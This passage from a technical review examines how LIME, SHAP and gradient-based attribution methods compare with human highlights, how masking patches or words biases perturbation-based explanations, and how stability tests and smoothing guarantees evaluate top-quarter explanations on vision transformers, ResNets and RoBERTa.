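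But those baselines assume that each method selects only four tokens. The peak rule selects more, and the two weak methods select between six and seven of the 15.3 phrases in an average text. The shuffled scores are a fairer baseline because they keep the number of peaks the same. Agreement between shuffled scores averages about 0.58 on tokens and 0.66 on phrases, so the methods' agreement exceeds chance by about 0.03 on both. Most of the apparent gain from using phrases therefore comes from having fewer, larger units to choose from.

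### Which methods match human highlights

In the 2023 comparison, LIME and Partition SHAP matched the annotators' highlights better than most gradient-based methods did. The paper is inconsistent about the plain gradient, which one passage ranks below these two methods and another appears to rank above them.

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) had found that gradient-based methods scored higher than the others on the same dataset. They used mean average precision, which needs no cut-off. For each highlighted token in a method's ranking, it calculates the share of tokens up to and including that one that are highlighted, then averages these shares. The table gives their results for BERT.

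| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, by length | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Plain gradient, averaged | 0.614 | 0.187 | 0.725 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Gradient times input, averaged | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

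Gradient times input appears twice because a network represents each token by hundreds of numbers, and the gradient values for those numbers can be combined into one score in different ways. The version that takes the length of the vector (the L2 norm) ranked first on all three datasets. Averaging the values instead lets positive and negative ones cancel out, and that version ranked last among the methods in the table on e-SNLI and tweets. The two versions differed by 0.27 on e-SNLI, more than the 0.15 between the plain gradient and LIME.

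This choice could account for much of the conflict with the 2023 results. In the follow-up, ignoring negative scores roughly halved the number of peaks for gradient times input, so its scores can't have been vector lengths, which are never negative. The plain gradient had the same number of peaks either way, which suggests that all its scores were positive. Nobody seems to have rerun the 2023 comparison with vector lengths to check.

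In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) favoured perturbation-based methods, but on much weaker evidence. They discussed individual texts and used their own expectations as the human standard. They tested SHAP and a form of occlusion that also varies the surrounding words, but not LIME.

In one example, BERT wrongly classified "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Removing "woman" lowered the probability of that class by 0.48. SHAP gave "woman" a score of 0.78, while the plain gradient gave it 0.27 and "smart" 0.25. SHAP's explanation is much clearer to read, but both methods would highlight "woman" if they could each highlight only one of the five words. Integrated Gradients would highlight "are" if it ranked the words by value and "smart" if it ranked them by magnitude.

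*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods with human highlights on 150 texts, using BERT. Its measure is the probability that a highlighted token scores higher than one that isn't highlighted, so chance is 0.5. On film-review sentences, Integrated Gradients scored 0.665 and LIME about 0.51. On ungrammatical sentences, Integrated Gradients scored 0.540 and LIME about 0.25. A score that far below chance means LIME tended to rank highlighted words below the others, which looks more like a problem with the signs of its scores than like noise.

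Human highlights are also an uncertain target. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), researchers trained four language models to direct attention to words that people had highlighted. On average, this improved classification in only 27 of 56 combinations of model and task.

The amount of text that people highlight also varies widely. In Atanasova and colleagues' data, people highlighted about 19% of the tokens in e-SNLI, 7% in film reviews and 49% in tweets. Keeping the top quarter would therefore select nearly four times as many tokens as people do in a film review, and half as many in a tweet. Even with a perfect ranking, the Jaccard index between the selected tokens and the human highlights would be only about 0.27 in an average review.

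*Learning to Explain* (2026) avoids this by setting $k$ to the average number of highlighted words in each dataset, which is 3 for film-review sentences, 9 for hateful posts and 15 for a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For the many sentences in that last collection with fewer than 15 tokens, the procedure selects the whole sentence.

### Recent studies that vary the cut-off

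Qureshi and colleagues used two rules to select words from hateful or bullying posts. One took the top $k$ words, with seven values of $k$ from 3 to 25, and the other took every word scoring above a threshold. They report one figure for each rule, not one for each $k$. On posts that mix Hindi and English, LIME's Jaccard index with human highlights was 0.27 under the top-$k$ rule, the best of four methods, but 0.11 under the threshold rule, slightly behind attention and Integrated Gradients. Removing the words that Integrated Gradients selected lowered the model's confidence by 0.41 under the top-$k$ rule and 0.82 under the threshold rule. They trained a separate model for each method, using that method to make the model match human highlights, so differences between methods partly reflect differences between models, but the two rules can still be compared within a method.

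Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues tried 5, 10, 50 and 100 tokens before settling on the top 20 for medical abstracts. Smaller selections made the Jaccard index vary more between pairs of methods, and larger ones added particles and other uninformative words without much changing which methods agreed best. Some of the extra variation in small selections is arithmetical, because the index can take only six values when each list has five different tokens.

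*PLEX* uses a network trained to reproduce LIME or SHAP scores, so its overlap with LIME at different values of $k$, the number of highlighted words, is weak evidence of how agreement between independently designed methods changes with $k$.

For images, *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on a ResNet-18 that detects melanoma. The human standard was an outline of the skin lesion in each of 500 photographs. Aksoy scaled every map to run from 0 to 1 and, at each of 19 thresholds, calculated the Jaccard index between the pixels above the threshold and the lesion. The table shows four of the methods. XRAI is a variant of Integrated Gradients that scores whole regions.

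| Threshold | XRAI | LIME | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.278 | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.233 | 0.157 | 0.127 | 0.042 |
| 0.7 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.067 | 0.020 |

LIME ranked fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its own result never changed. Aksoy attributes this stability to LIME's use of superpixels. But superpixels with different scores would still drop out one by one as the threshold rose, so the LIME maps had probably been reduced to a yes-or-no selection before the threshold was applied.

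With a score threshold, the number of pixels kept also varies by method. A map with a few extreme values keeps very little at 0.5, while a smoother map may keep half the image. Keeping the top quarter of pixels would give every method the same area, but that area would be too large for most of these lesions. The middle third of lesions by size covered between 7% and 14% of the photograph. If a lesion covers 10%, selecting a quarter of the pixels can't give a Jaccard index above 0.4, even if the selection includes the entire lesion.

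## How the way patches and words are removed changes LIME and SHAP

Explanations from perturbation-based methods depend partly on what the method puts in place of a missing feature. LIME, for example, can highlight different patches for the same prediction when only the fill colour of the hidden patches changes.

A residual network needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a patch means replacing its pixels with another colour, such as black. A photograph with black squares is unlike the training images, so both the squares and the missing content affect the network's output. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this distortion missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*.

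### Measuring the bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on clean and on masked inputs. If $p_c$ is the share of clean inputs for which the model predicts class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$B = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

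which is zero when the shares are equal.

Suppose a model labels 50 of 100 brain scans "tumour" and 50 "healthy". After random masking it labels 20 "tumour" and 80 "healthy". The bias is

$$B = 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} \approx -0.18 + 0.38 \approx 0.19.$$

The formula uses only totals, so it can miss large changes. If masking switched 25 of 100 predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and another 25 from "healthy" to "tumour", half of the predictions would be different, but the bias would still be zero.

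Some of the shift may also be reasonable, because "healthy" is a sensible answer when the mask covers the tumour. But hidden tumours probably don't explain all of it. Sridhar and colleagues found that predictions still shifted towards "healthy" when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

### Black patches on a ResNet and a vision transformer

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches at the usual image size. For the ResNet, they painted the removed patches black. For ViT-S, they could drop the tokens of the removed patches instead, because self-attention works on any number of tokens. The remaining tokens kept their original positions.

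With half the patches black, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. The ResNet's new predictions were already largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones when a quarter of the image was black, which is the amount a comprehensiveness test on the top quarter removes.

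Filling the removed patches with the dataset's average colour or with random colours gave similar results to black. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly recognise a fully blurred photograph. The transformer was much less biased than the ResNet even when both received black patches, so dropping tokens explains only part of the difference between them.

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) introduces a substitute for token dropping that works on convolutional networks. The method, called layer masking, tracks the hidden region through the network. Before each convolution, it fills the region's edge with averages of neighbouring visible values, so the network never processes a sharp black border. With half the patches removed at random, an unmodified ResNet-50 classified more than 70% of ImageNet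 photographs correctly.

They also measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of patches removed. A smaller area means that accuracy fell sooner.

| How ResNet-50's patches were removed | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With black or grey patches, removing patches at random did more damage than removing the most salient ones first. Random scores would therefore do better on a deletion test than a map of the features that matter for the class. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to scattered squares looking like a maze, whereas the most salient patches usually form one connected block. With layer masking, the damage from random removal falls between that from removing the most salient patches first and that from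 removing the least salient first, as it should.

The outline of a mask can also reveal the object it covers. A black mask in the shape of a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the ResNet used such outlines for some classes, even after it had been trained on images with greyed-out regions.

### LIME under eight fill colours

Jain and colleagues explained each prediction with LIME eight times, filling the removed patches with a different colour each time. The colours were all the combinations of red, green and blue at zero or full strength, which include black and white. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the top $k$ patches using the Jaccard index and averaged the result over the 10,000 photographs.

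On the ResNet, the explanations agreed only slightly more than random ones, which have a Jaccard index of about 0.14 for 49 patches and 0.05 for 20. So for the same network and photograph, an explanation made with white patches gave little indication of what LIME would have highlighted with black ones.

LIME's sampling probably makes this worse. If Jain and colleagues kept the default setting in LIME's image software, nearly every mask hid about half of the patches, well past the point at which the ResNet's predictions stop reflecting what the photograph shows. However, LIME fits the score of the original class, which may still contain some information.

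Jain and colleagues don't report how well two LIME runs with the same colour but different random masks agree. They estimated 196 coefficients from 1,000 masks, so sampling noise may account for some of the inconsistency. The vision transformer scored perfectly on this test only because dropping tokens involves no colour, so its score doesn't show that LIME is accurate on transformers or that a second run would pick the same patches.

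A removal test gave more information about accuracy. Jain and colleagues removed the top $k$ patches and counted how many photographs kept their original prediction. For each network they tried four rankings:

- LIME's ranking for that network
- LIME's ranking for a copy trained from another random seed
- LIME's ranking for the other architecture
- a random ranking

On the ResNet, all four rankings changed predictions at about the same rate, so the test did not distinguish LIME's rankings from the random one. On the transformer, its own LIME ranking changed predictions fastest, followed by the copy's. The ResNet's ranking and the random one changed few predictions.

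The ResNet result alone doesn't prove that its LIME explanations were random, since the test also blacked out patches and the bias could have hidden real differences. The transformer result is stronger evidence, because removing patches according to those explanations barely changed any of the transformer's predictions. If both networks rely mainly on the object in the photograph, a good explanation of the ResNet should beat a random ranking on the transformer as well.

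Balasubramanian and Feizi separated the two effects by changing how LIME removed patches while keeping the test the same. They used LIME to explain ResNet-50's predictions for 512 photographs, then greyed out the 20 top-ranked segments in each.

| Removal inside LIME, 16 × 16 patches | Accuracy after greying out the top 20 (lower is better) | Jaccard index of the top 20 with the object's outline |
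|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.701 | 0.087 |
| Grey | 0.609 | 0.113 |
| Layer masking | 0.334 | 0.186 |

Since the network and the test were the same in each row, the differences come from LIME's explanations. Layer masking did best even though the test used grey, which should favour the version of LIME that also used grey. The ranking was the same with two kinds of superpixel. Overlap with the object's outline is weaker evidence because a network may rely on the background.

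Retraining also helped the ResNet. Jain and colleagues trained new copies of both networks on photographs with half the patches removed at random. The new ResNet kept its predictions until many more patches had been removed, and its own LIME explanation now ranked first in the removal test. The new transformer behaved almost as before. As with ROAR, though, these results describe the retrained model rather than the original.

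### Removing words from a text

Deleting a word is easier than deleting part of a photograph, but it still changes the rest of the text. In an example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022), the attention from "metric" to "amazing" is 0.07. Deleting "is" raises it to 0.12, because the other two words become neighbours. Replacing "is" with a marker for unknown words raises it only to 0.08.

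Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model never learned how to respond to the unfamiliar texts created by removing words, so its response depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers that set its initial weights. If the model's confidence drops when a word is removed, the removal did cause the drop, but people expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from data.

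Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with the mask token always produces the same input, which never occurred in the sentiment training. Every explanation therefore depends on the model's output for that input, which the training data did not determine.

Hase and colleagues suggest training models on masked texts from the start. They add a copy of each training text that keeps only a random 5% to 50% of its tokens. This made their models much more robust to masking but lowered their accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach, using a model designed to support masked tokens.

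The way words are removed doesn't always change how explanation methods compare in faithfulness tests. *SyntaxShap* (2024) tested explanations of text generation by either blocking attention to the unimportant tokens or replacing them with random ones. The methods kept the same relative performance on both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The experiment varied the removal only in the faithfulness test, not when producing the explanations.

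### What SHAP means by an absent feature

The Shapley formula requires an output $f(S)$ for every set $S$ of present features. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews three common ways to define this output. The baseline version replaces absent features with fixed values. The marginal version averages over their values in the data, regardless of which features are present and what values those have. The conditional version averages over the values that occur in the data alongside those of the present features.

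The scores can differ even for the simple model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, if $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data and both average zero. At the input $(1,1)$, with zero as the baseline, the first two versions give $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. In the conditional version, knowing $x_2$ is enough to know $x_1$, so $f(\{2\})=1$ and each feature scores ½. Neighbouring patches and words also carry overlapping information, so the scores can differ in the same way for photographs and texts.

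With a vision transformer, one can also remove patches by blocking attention to them. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) does this at every layer, either in the original model or in one fine-tuned on randomly masked images.

### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. A classifier with $m$ classes produces a list $z$ of $m$ raw scores, called logits, before converting them into probabilities. Their method, MCal, replaces this list with

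$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is an $m\times m$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $m$ numbers. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for each masked input matches the model's prediction for the same input without the mask. The fitting problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution. For a brain-scan model with four classes, one correction has only 20 parameters. In the main version, they fit a separate correction for each share of masked features.

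The 2025 preprint *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* tested MCal on medical data with ViT-B/16 for images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, for tabular data. Masking replaced image patches with black ones, words with a placeholder word and tabular values with averages. The table gives the preprint's bias figures. "Built-in removal" means blocked attention for the first two models and XGBoost's own handling of missing values.

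| Data | Model | No correction | Built-in removal | Retraining | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | ViT-B/16 | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | ViT-B/16 | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | ViT-B/16 | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA | Llama | 0.161 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA | Llama | 0.189 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
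| PhysioNet | XGBoost | 0.117 | 0.081 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer | XGBoost | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography | XGBoost | 0.106 | 0.285 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal reduced the bias by a factor of at least 15 on every dataset and beat retraining on all but the brain scans. But the comparison favours MCal, which had a separate correction for each masking rate, while retraining produced one model for all rates. MCal usually did worse than retraining when it used a single correction for all rates. Retraining also sometimes beat MCal in longer training runs on the tabular data. Retraining Llama barely helped on one set of questions and slightly increased the bias on the other, though this may reflect a problem with that training run rather than with retraining in general.

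Blocking attention hardly reduced the bias on the medical images and increased it on the brain scans. By contrast, Jain and colleagues found that dropping tokens eliminated the skew on ImageNet. One possible reason for the difference is that ImageNet has no class for the absence of an object. Removing patches from a brain scan also removes evidence of a tumour, even if the model ignores those patches completely.

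Changing the fill colour was no more reliable. Replacing black with the average colour lowered the bias from 0.170 to 0.097 on chest X-rays but raised it from 0.187 to 0.420 on breast tissue.

Sridhar and colleagues also report better explanations after the correction. On the brain scans, sufficiency fell for both LIME and SHAP, which is an improvement, but the paper shows this only as curves, without exact values. Comprehensiveness also fell. A lower value normally indicates a worse explanation, but they interpret it as a sign that the model is more robust.

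A change of scale could produce both results. The axes of the sufficiency plots extend to 10, and probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the tests must use logits. If $W$ halved every logit, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would both halve while every ranking stayed the same. Testing the old and new rankings on the same model would show whether the explanations improved.

### A flaw inside the model or a shift in its outputs?

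Sridhar and colleagues conclude from these results that missingness bias is often "superficial", meaning that it distorts the model's outputs rather than its internal representations. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* also focuses on the outputs. It finds that models give unreliable probabilities for the inputs that explanation methods create, and it recalibrates those probabilities.

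For class frequencies, the evidence supports this view. But correcting the frequencies need not change an explanation. LIME and SHAP scores for a logit are weighted sums of the outputs on masked inputs. If $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is the score of feature $i$ for class $k$, a single linear correction changes the score for class $y$ to

$$\phi_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_k W_{yk}\,\phi_i^{(k)},$$

provided LIME or KernelSHAP uses the same masks before and after. The constant $b$ drops out. In the example with 100 scans, adding a suitable constant to the "tumour" logit could restore the even split and reduce the bias from 0.19 to zero, yet the LIME and SHAP scores for that logit would stay exactly the same.

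A shift that depends only on how many features are hidden would add the same amount to every feature's Shapley value. It could change signs, and therefore rankings by magnitude, but not rankings by value. To change rankings by value, the correction has to mix the maps for different classes, for example by subtracting part of the "healthy" map from the "tumour" map. For models with many classes, Sridhar and colleagues suggest a diagonal $W$ to avoid overfitting. A single diagonal correction only rescales each class's map, so it wouldn't reorder the features unless it reversed the sign.

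The eight-colour experiment is therefore evidence of a deeper problem in ResNets. The patches LIME picked with different fill colours agreed little better than chance. If each colour had only shifted the outputs by a constant, LIME would have picked the same patches every time, apart from sampling noise. This suggests that the effect of a fill colour depends on which patches it covers. Layer masking also improved LIME without changing any weights, by keeping the fill from interfering with the visible patches as the network processes them. The two views may each be right about different models. Sridhar and colleagues didn't test a convolutional network, and they acknowledge that a linear correction may work less well on some kinds of model.

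### Disagreement that comes from the removal procedure

Some of the disagreement between attribution methods may reflect how each one removes features. LIME's image software fills a hidden superpixel with its average colour, while Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black baseline for Integrated Gradients, so a comparison with these settings changes both the method and the baseline. Neely and colleagues' comparison on DistilBERT, which used the padding token for Integrated Gradients, may also have changed both if LIME deleted words, as it does by default. The plain gradient masks nothing, so any effect of masking on LIME adds to the disagreement between the two.

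Using the same fill for every method would remove this source of disagreement, but the methods could then agree only because the fill affects them in the same way. For example, if black patches cause a network to classify an image as a maze, LIME and KernelSHAP may both give high scores to the patches whose removal completes the maze pattern.

Running each method twice, with the same masks but different fills, would give a baseline for judging the overlap between methods. If LIME with black patches and LIME with grey patches shared only 40% of their top quarter of patches, a 40% overlap between LIME and SHAP would not be evidence that the methods differ in anything beyond the fill. Jain and colleagues ran this kind of check only for LIME, and neither they nor Balasubramanian and Feizi compared LIME with SHAP, so how much of the disagreement comes from removal is still unknown. Stability tests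 also start from masked inputs and are open to the same bias.

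## Stability of top-quarter explanations on vision transformers, ResNets and RoBERTa

If a few patches explain a prediction, revealing a few more at random should not change it. Jin and colleagues compared attribution methods on this basis, but they kept only the top quarter of each explanation, so all their results depend on that cutoff.

The image tests covered a vision transformer, ResNet50 and ResNet18 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each of 1,000 classes. A top-quarter explanation keeps 49 of a photograph's 196 patches and hides the other 147. The text tests covered versions of RoBERTa trained on six TweetEval tasks, such as recognising irony, hate speech or emotion, with 10,653 tweets in total. The methods were LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, MFABA (a newer gradient-based method built around the model's decision boundary) and a random choice of features.

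### Hard stability and the stability rate

The test starts from the masked input, with only the selected features visible, and records the class the model predicts. It then reveals up to $r$ hidden features and checks whether the predicted class changes. The number $r$ is called the radius.

In one example, the patches that LIME selected were enough for the vision transformer to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle. Adding three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

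A selection is hard stable at radius $r$ if no addition of up to $r$ features changes the class. The stability rate is more lenient and measures the share of additions that leave the class unchanged. Write $c(S)$ for the class that the model predicts when only the features in $S$ are visible, and $\mathcal{A}_r$ for the collection of all sets of at most $r$ hidden features. Then

$$\tau_r = \frac{\big|\{A\in\mathcal{A}_r : c(S\cup A)=c(S)\}\big|}{|\mathcal{A}_r|}.$$

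A rate of 1 is the same as hard stability. One bad addition among thousands destroys hard stability but barely changes the rate.

Checking every addition soon becomes impractical as the radius grows. With 147 hidden patches, there are 10,879 possible additions at a radius of 2 and about 553 million at a radius of 5.

### Why 150 samples are enough

Jin and colleagues estimate the rate by sampling:

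1. Choose how many patches to add, from 0 to $r$. The probability of adding $j$ patches is proportional to $\binom{147}{j}$, the number of sets of that size.
2. Pick that many hidden patches at random and reveal them.
3. Run the model and note whether the class matches the one for the selection alone.
4. Repeat $N$ times. The share of matches is the estimate $\hat\tau_r$.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $N$ independent yes-or-no results is likely to be from the true probability:

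$$\Pr\big(|\hat\tau_r-\tau_r|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$, the accepted risk of a larger error, and solving for $N$ gives

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0.1. The formula then gives $\ln 20/0.02\approx 149.8$, so 150 samples are enough, regardless of the number of features or the size of the model. Halving the error would take 600 samples.

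In an early draft, Jin and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a SHAP explanation of a photograph of a cardoon. At a radius of 4, 145 of 150 samples (96.7%) kept the class, so the true rate is at least 86.7%, with 90% confidence.

An error of 0.1 is large, but it applies to a single explanation. An average over 2,000 photographs uses 300,000 predictions, so its sampling error at the same confidence is about 0.2 percentage points. The small number of samples per photograph is therefore not a good reason to doubt the study's comparison of methods.

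The same samples can also give evidence about hard stability. If all of them keep the class, then

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

samples are enough to conclude that the true rate is at least $1-\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, that takes only 22 samples. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but it is a much weaker claim, since up to a tenth of the additions could still change the class. If exactly one of the 10,879 additions at a radius of 2 did so, 150 samples would miss it almost 99% of the time.

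### How many patches a radius really adds

Large sets of patches far outnumber small ones, so uniform sampling rarely adds only a few patches. The figures below follow from the definition, and Jin and colleagues do not discuss them.

| Radius | Average number of patches added | Share of samples that add the full number | Average number of visible patches, of 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 | 98.6% | 51.0 |
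| 10 | 9.9 | 93% | 58.9 |
| 50 | 49.1 | 50% | 98.1 |
| 100 | 73.5 | almost none | 122.5 |
| 147 | 73.5 | almost none | 122.5 |

At small radii, "up to $r$" in practice means "exactly $r$". At large radii, the radius hardly matters, because most sets drawn from the hidden patches contain about half of those patches. From a radius of about 90, the rate can change by at most 0.3 percentage points for any model and explanation.

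The rate at radius 100 therefore does not measure what happens when exactly 100 patches are added. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative definition that adds exactly $r$ features, which at radius 100 would leave 149 patches visible instead of about 123. They also suggest a stricter version that takes the lowest of these exact rates up to $r$, so that a low rate for small additions is not hidden by the more numerous larger ones.

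Tweets reach this plateau much sooner. They average 28 tokens in Jin and colleagues' draft, so a typical explanation keeps 7 tokens and hides 21. The average addition therefore cannot exceed 10.5 tokens. When the radius is larger than the number of hidden tokens in a tweet, the study repeats the last available rate, so the far end of the RoBERTa curves adds little information about tweets of ordinary length.

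### The earlier guarantee from smoothing

Sampling can't rule out a rare addition that changes the prediction. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, had sought a guarantee that covers every addition. In their opening example, a vision transformer recognised a goldfish from the top quarter of patches chosen by SHAP, but adding one more patch changed its prediction to "axolotl".

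Xue and colleagues obtain the guarantee by replacing the classifier with a smoothed version, which averages the original model's class probabilities over many random masks. Each mask keeps any given feature with probability $\lambda$ and hides it otherwise. Smaller values of $\lambda$ mean stronger smoothing.

Revealing one more feature affects this average only through the masks that keep the feature, which are a share $\lambda$ of the total. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the average for any class changes by at most $\lambda$. After $r$ additions, the leading class can have lost at most $r\lambda$ and its closest rival can have gained at most $r\lambda$. The prediction is therefore safe up to the radius

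$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the smoothed probabilities of the two leading classes for the selection alone. With $\lambda=1/8$ and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, this is 2.4, so any two patches can be added safely.

The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, which limits the radius to $1/(2\lambda)$. A guarantee for even one patch needs $\lambda\le 1/2$, so the model has to work with half of the features missing on average. Jin and colleagues' draft shows what this costs in accuracy, with ImageNet photographs for the vision transformer and tweets sorted by emotion for RoBERTa:

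| $\lambda$ | Largest possible guaranteed radius | Accuracy of vision transformer | Accuracy of RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | none | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

Xue and colleagues found the sharpest loss of accuracy on ResNet50. They suspect that the transformer architecture copes better with missing features.

Averaging over all possible masks would normally take $2^n$ predictions for $n$ features. The method needs only 64, because the guarantee holds as long as each feature is visible with probability $\lambda$, even if features are not masked independently. Each feature gets a fixed position on a circle with 64 steps, and each mask keeps the features within an arc covering a share $\lambda$ of the circle. Rotating the arc through all 64 positions gives the exact average.

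The guaranteed radii are probably much smaller than the true ones. Xue and colleagues searched 250 photographs for additions that would change the smoothed classifier's prediction, and often found none even at a radius of half the image. The search may have missed some, but the formula has to allow for the worst possible model, and few real models will come close to that.

Xue and colleagues also compared LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient without fixing the selection at a quarter of the features. For each input, they added features in the order given by a method until the selection gave the same class as the full input, adding any one more feature to the selection didn't change that class, and removing any one unselected feature from the full input didn't change it either. SHAP tended to need the fewest features and the plain gradient the most. Many of the curves were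 close together, and they don't consider the results decisive.

### LIME and SHAP were the most stable on photographs

The methods differed more clearly in stability rate. On the image classifiers, Jin and colleagues found higher rates for LIME and SHAP than for Integrated Gradients and MFABA, and all four had higher rates than random selection. On RoBERTa, the methods were hard to tell apart. The paper shows these results as curves and does not give average rates. It later appeared at NeurIPS, where the poster showed the same order on images and smaller differences on RoBERTa.

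The methods find patches that keep the model's prediction more stable than a randomly selected quarter of the photograph does.

The advantage of LIME and SHAP over the gradient-based methods is harder to interpret, because the test resembles the way these two methods work. Both rely on masked photographs, and at a radius of 50 the stability test shows the model half of the patches on average, as LIME's image software does by default. Integrated Gradients never hides individual patches. These results give someone who wants to know which patches can stand alone good reason to prefer LIME or SHAP, but they do not show that the two methods' scores describe the model better in general.

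The weaker result on RoBERTa has at least two possible explanations, neither of which the study tests. The emotion task has only four classes, so if the classes were equally common, two unrelated predictions would match about 25% of the time, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 classes. High agreement by chance leaves less room for methods to differ. A top quarter of seven tokens may also be too small to separate the methods.

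Jin and colleagues also report that their sampling method "certifies more" than smoothing does, but the two curves they compare measure different things. The smoothing curve gives the share of inputs for which no addition can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. The sampling curve gives the average share of random additions that leave the original classifier's prediction unchanged, which is a much easier standard to meet. Even so, heavy smoothing with $\lambda=1/8$ was competitive on RoBERTa at small radii. The smoothing guarantees did not distinguish the attribution methods, which is unsurprising when the largest possible radius is 4.

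### Similar selections with different rates

Two explanations can share most of their patches and still differ greatly in stability. In one photograph on DebugML, a research blog where the study's researchers present their work, LIME's and SHAP's selections look much alike, but at a radius of 2 the stability rate was 0.37 for LIME's and 0.76 for SHAP's. If each estimate used 150 samples, sampling error alone would produce so large a gap less than once in 10,000 times.

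A rate of 0.37 means that revealing two random patches changed the predicted class 63% of the time. The model's scores for the leading classes must have been nearly tied when its input was only LIME's selection, so one or two patches in SHAP's selection but not in LIME's could easily account for the difference.

The stability rate counts every change of class equally, however small the change in the model's output. In an example from Jin and colleagues' draft, a few extra patches changed the prediction for a SHAP selection from "cardoon" to "artichoke". The new probabilities were 50.2% for artichoke and 49.7% for cardoon. The two plants are closely related and their probabilities were nearly equal, but the rate counts this the same as the change from sea turtle to coral reef. The measure reduces scores to a selection and probabilities to a single class. Also recording the drop in the original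 class's probability would show which changes are serious.

We also can't tell from one photograph how often similar selections have different rates. The study does not measure overlap between methods, so it leaves open whether LIME and SHAP usually choose the same patches. Even methods with similar average rates could choose different ones. In a photograph of two goldfish, one method might select the left fish and another the right, and both selections could be perfectly stable without sharing a patch. Any measured overlap would have to be compared with the 25% of their patches that two unrelated quarters share on average by chance.

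### Stable selections that give a different class

The rate compares the model's predictions for masked inputs with one another and never uses its prediction for the complete input, so a selection can be perfectly stable and still be a poor explanation. This follows from the definition of the rate; Jin and colleagues did not test it.

The function from the worked example shows the problem:

$$f(x)=12\,x_1x_2x_3^4+0.3\,x_1+0.1\,x_2+3.5\,x_4.$$

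Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" when $f$ is above 8 and "negative" otherwise. The complete input scores 15.9, so the prediction is positive. Keeping the top quarter leaves one feature, and no feature scores above 8 on its own, so every method's selection gives a negative prediction.

| Selected feature | Stability rate, $r=1$ | Stability rate, $r=2$ | Stability rate, $r=3$ | Additions up to $r=2$ that give the original class |
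|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (SHAP) | 100% | 86% | 75% | 14% |
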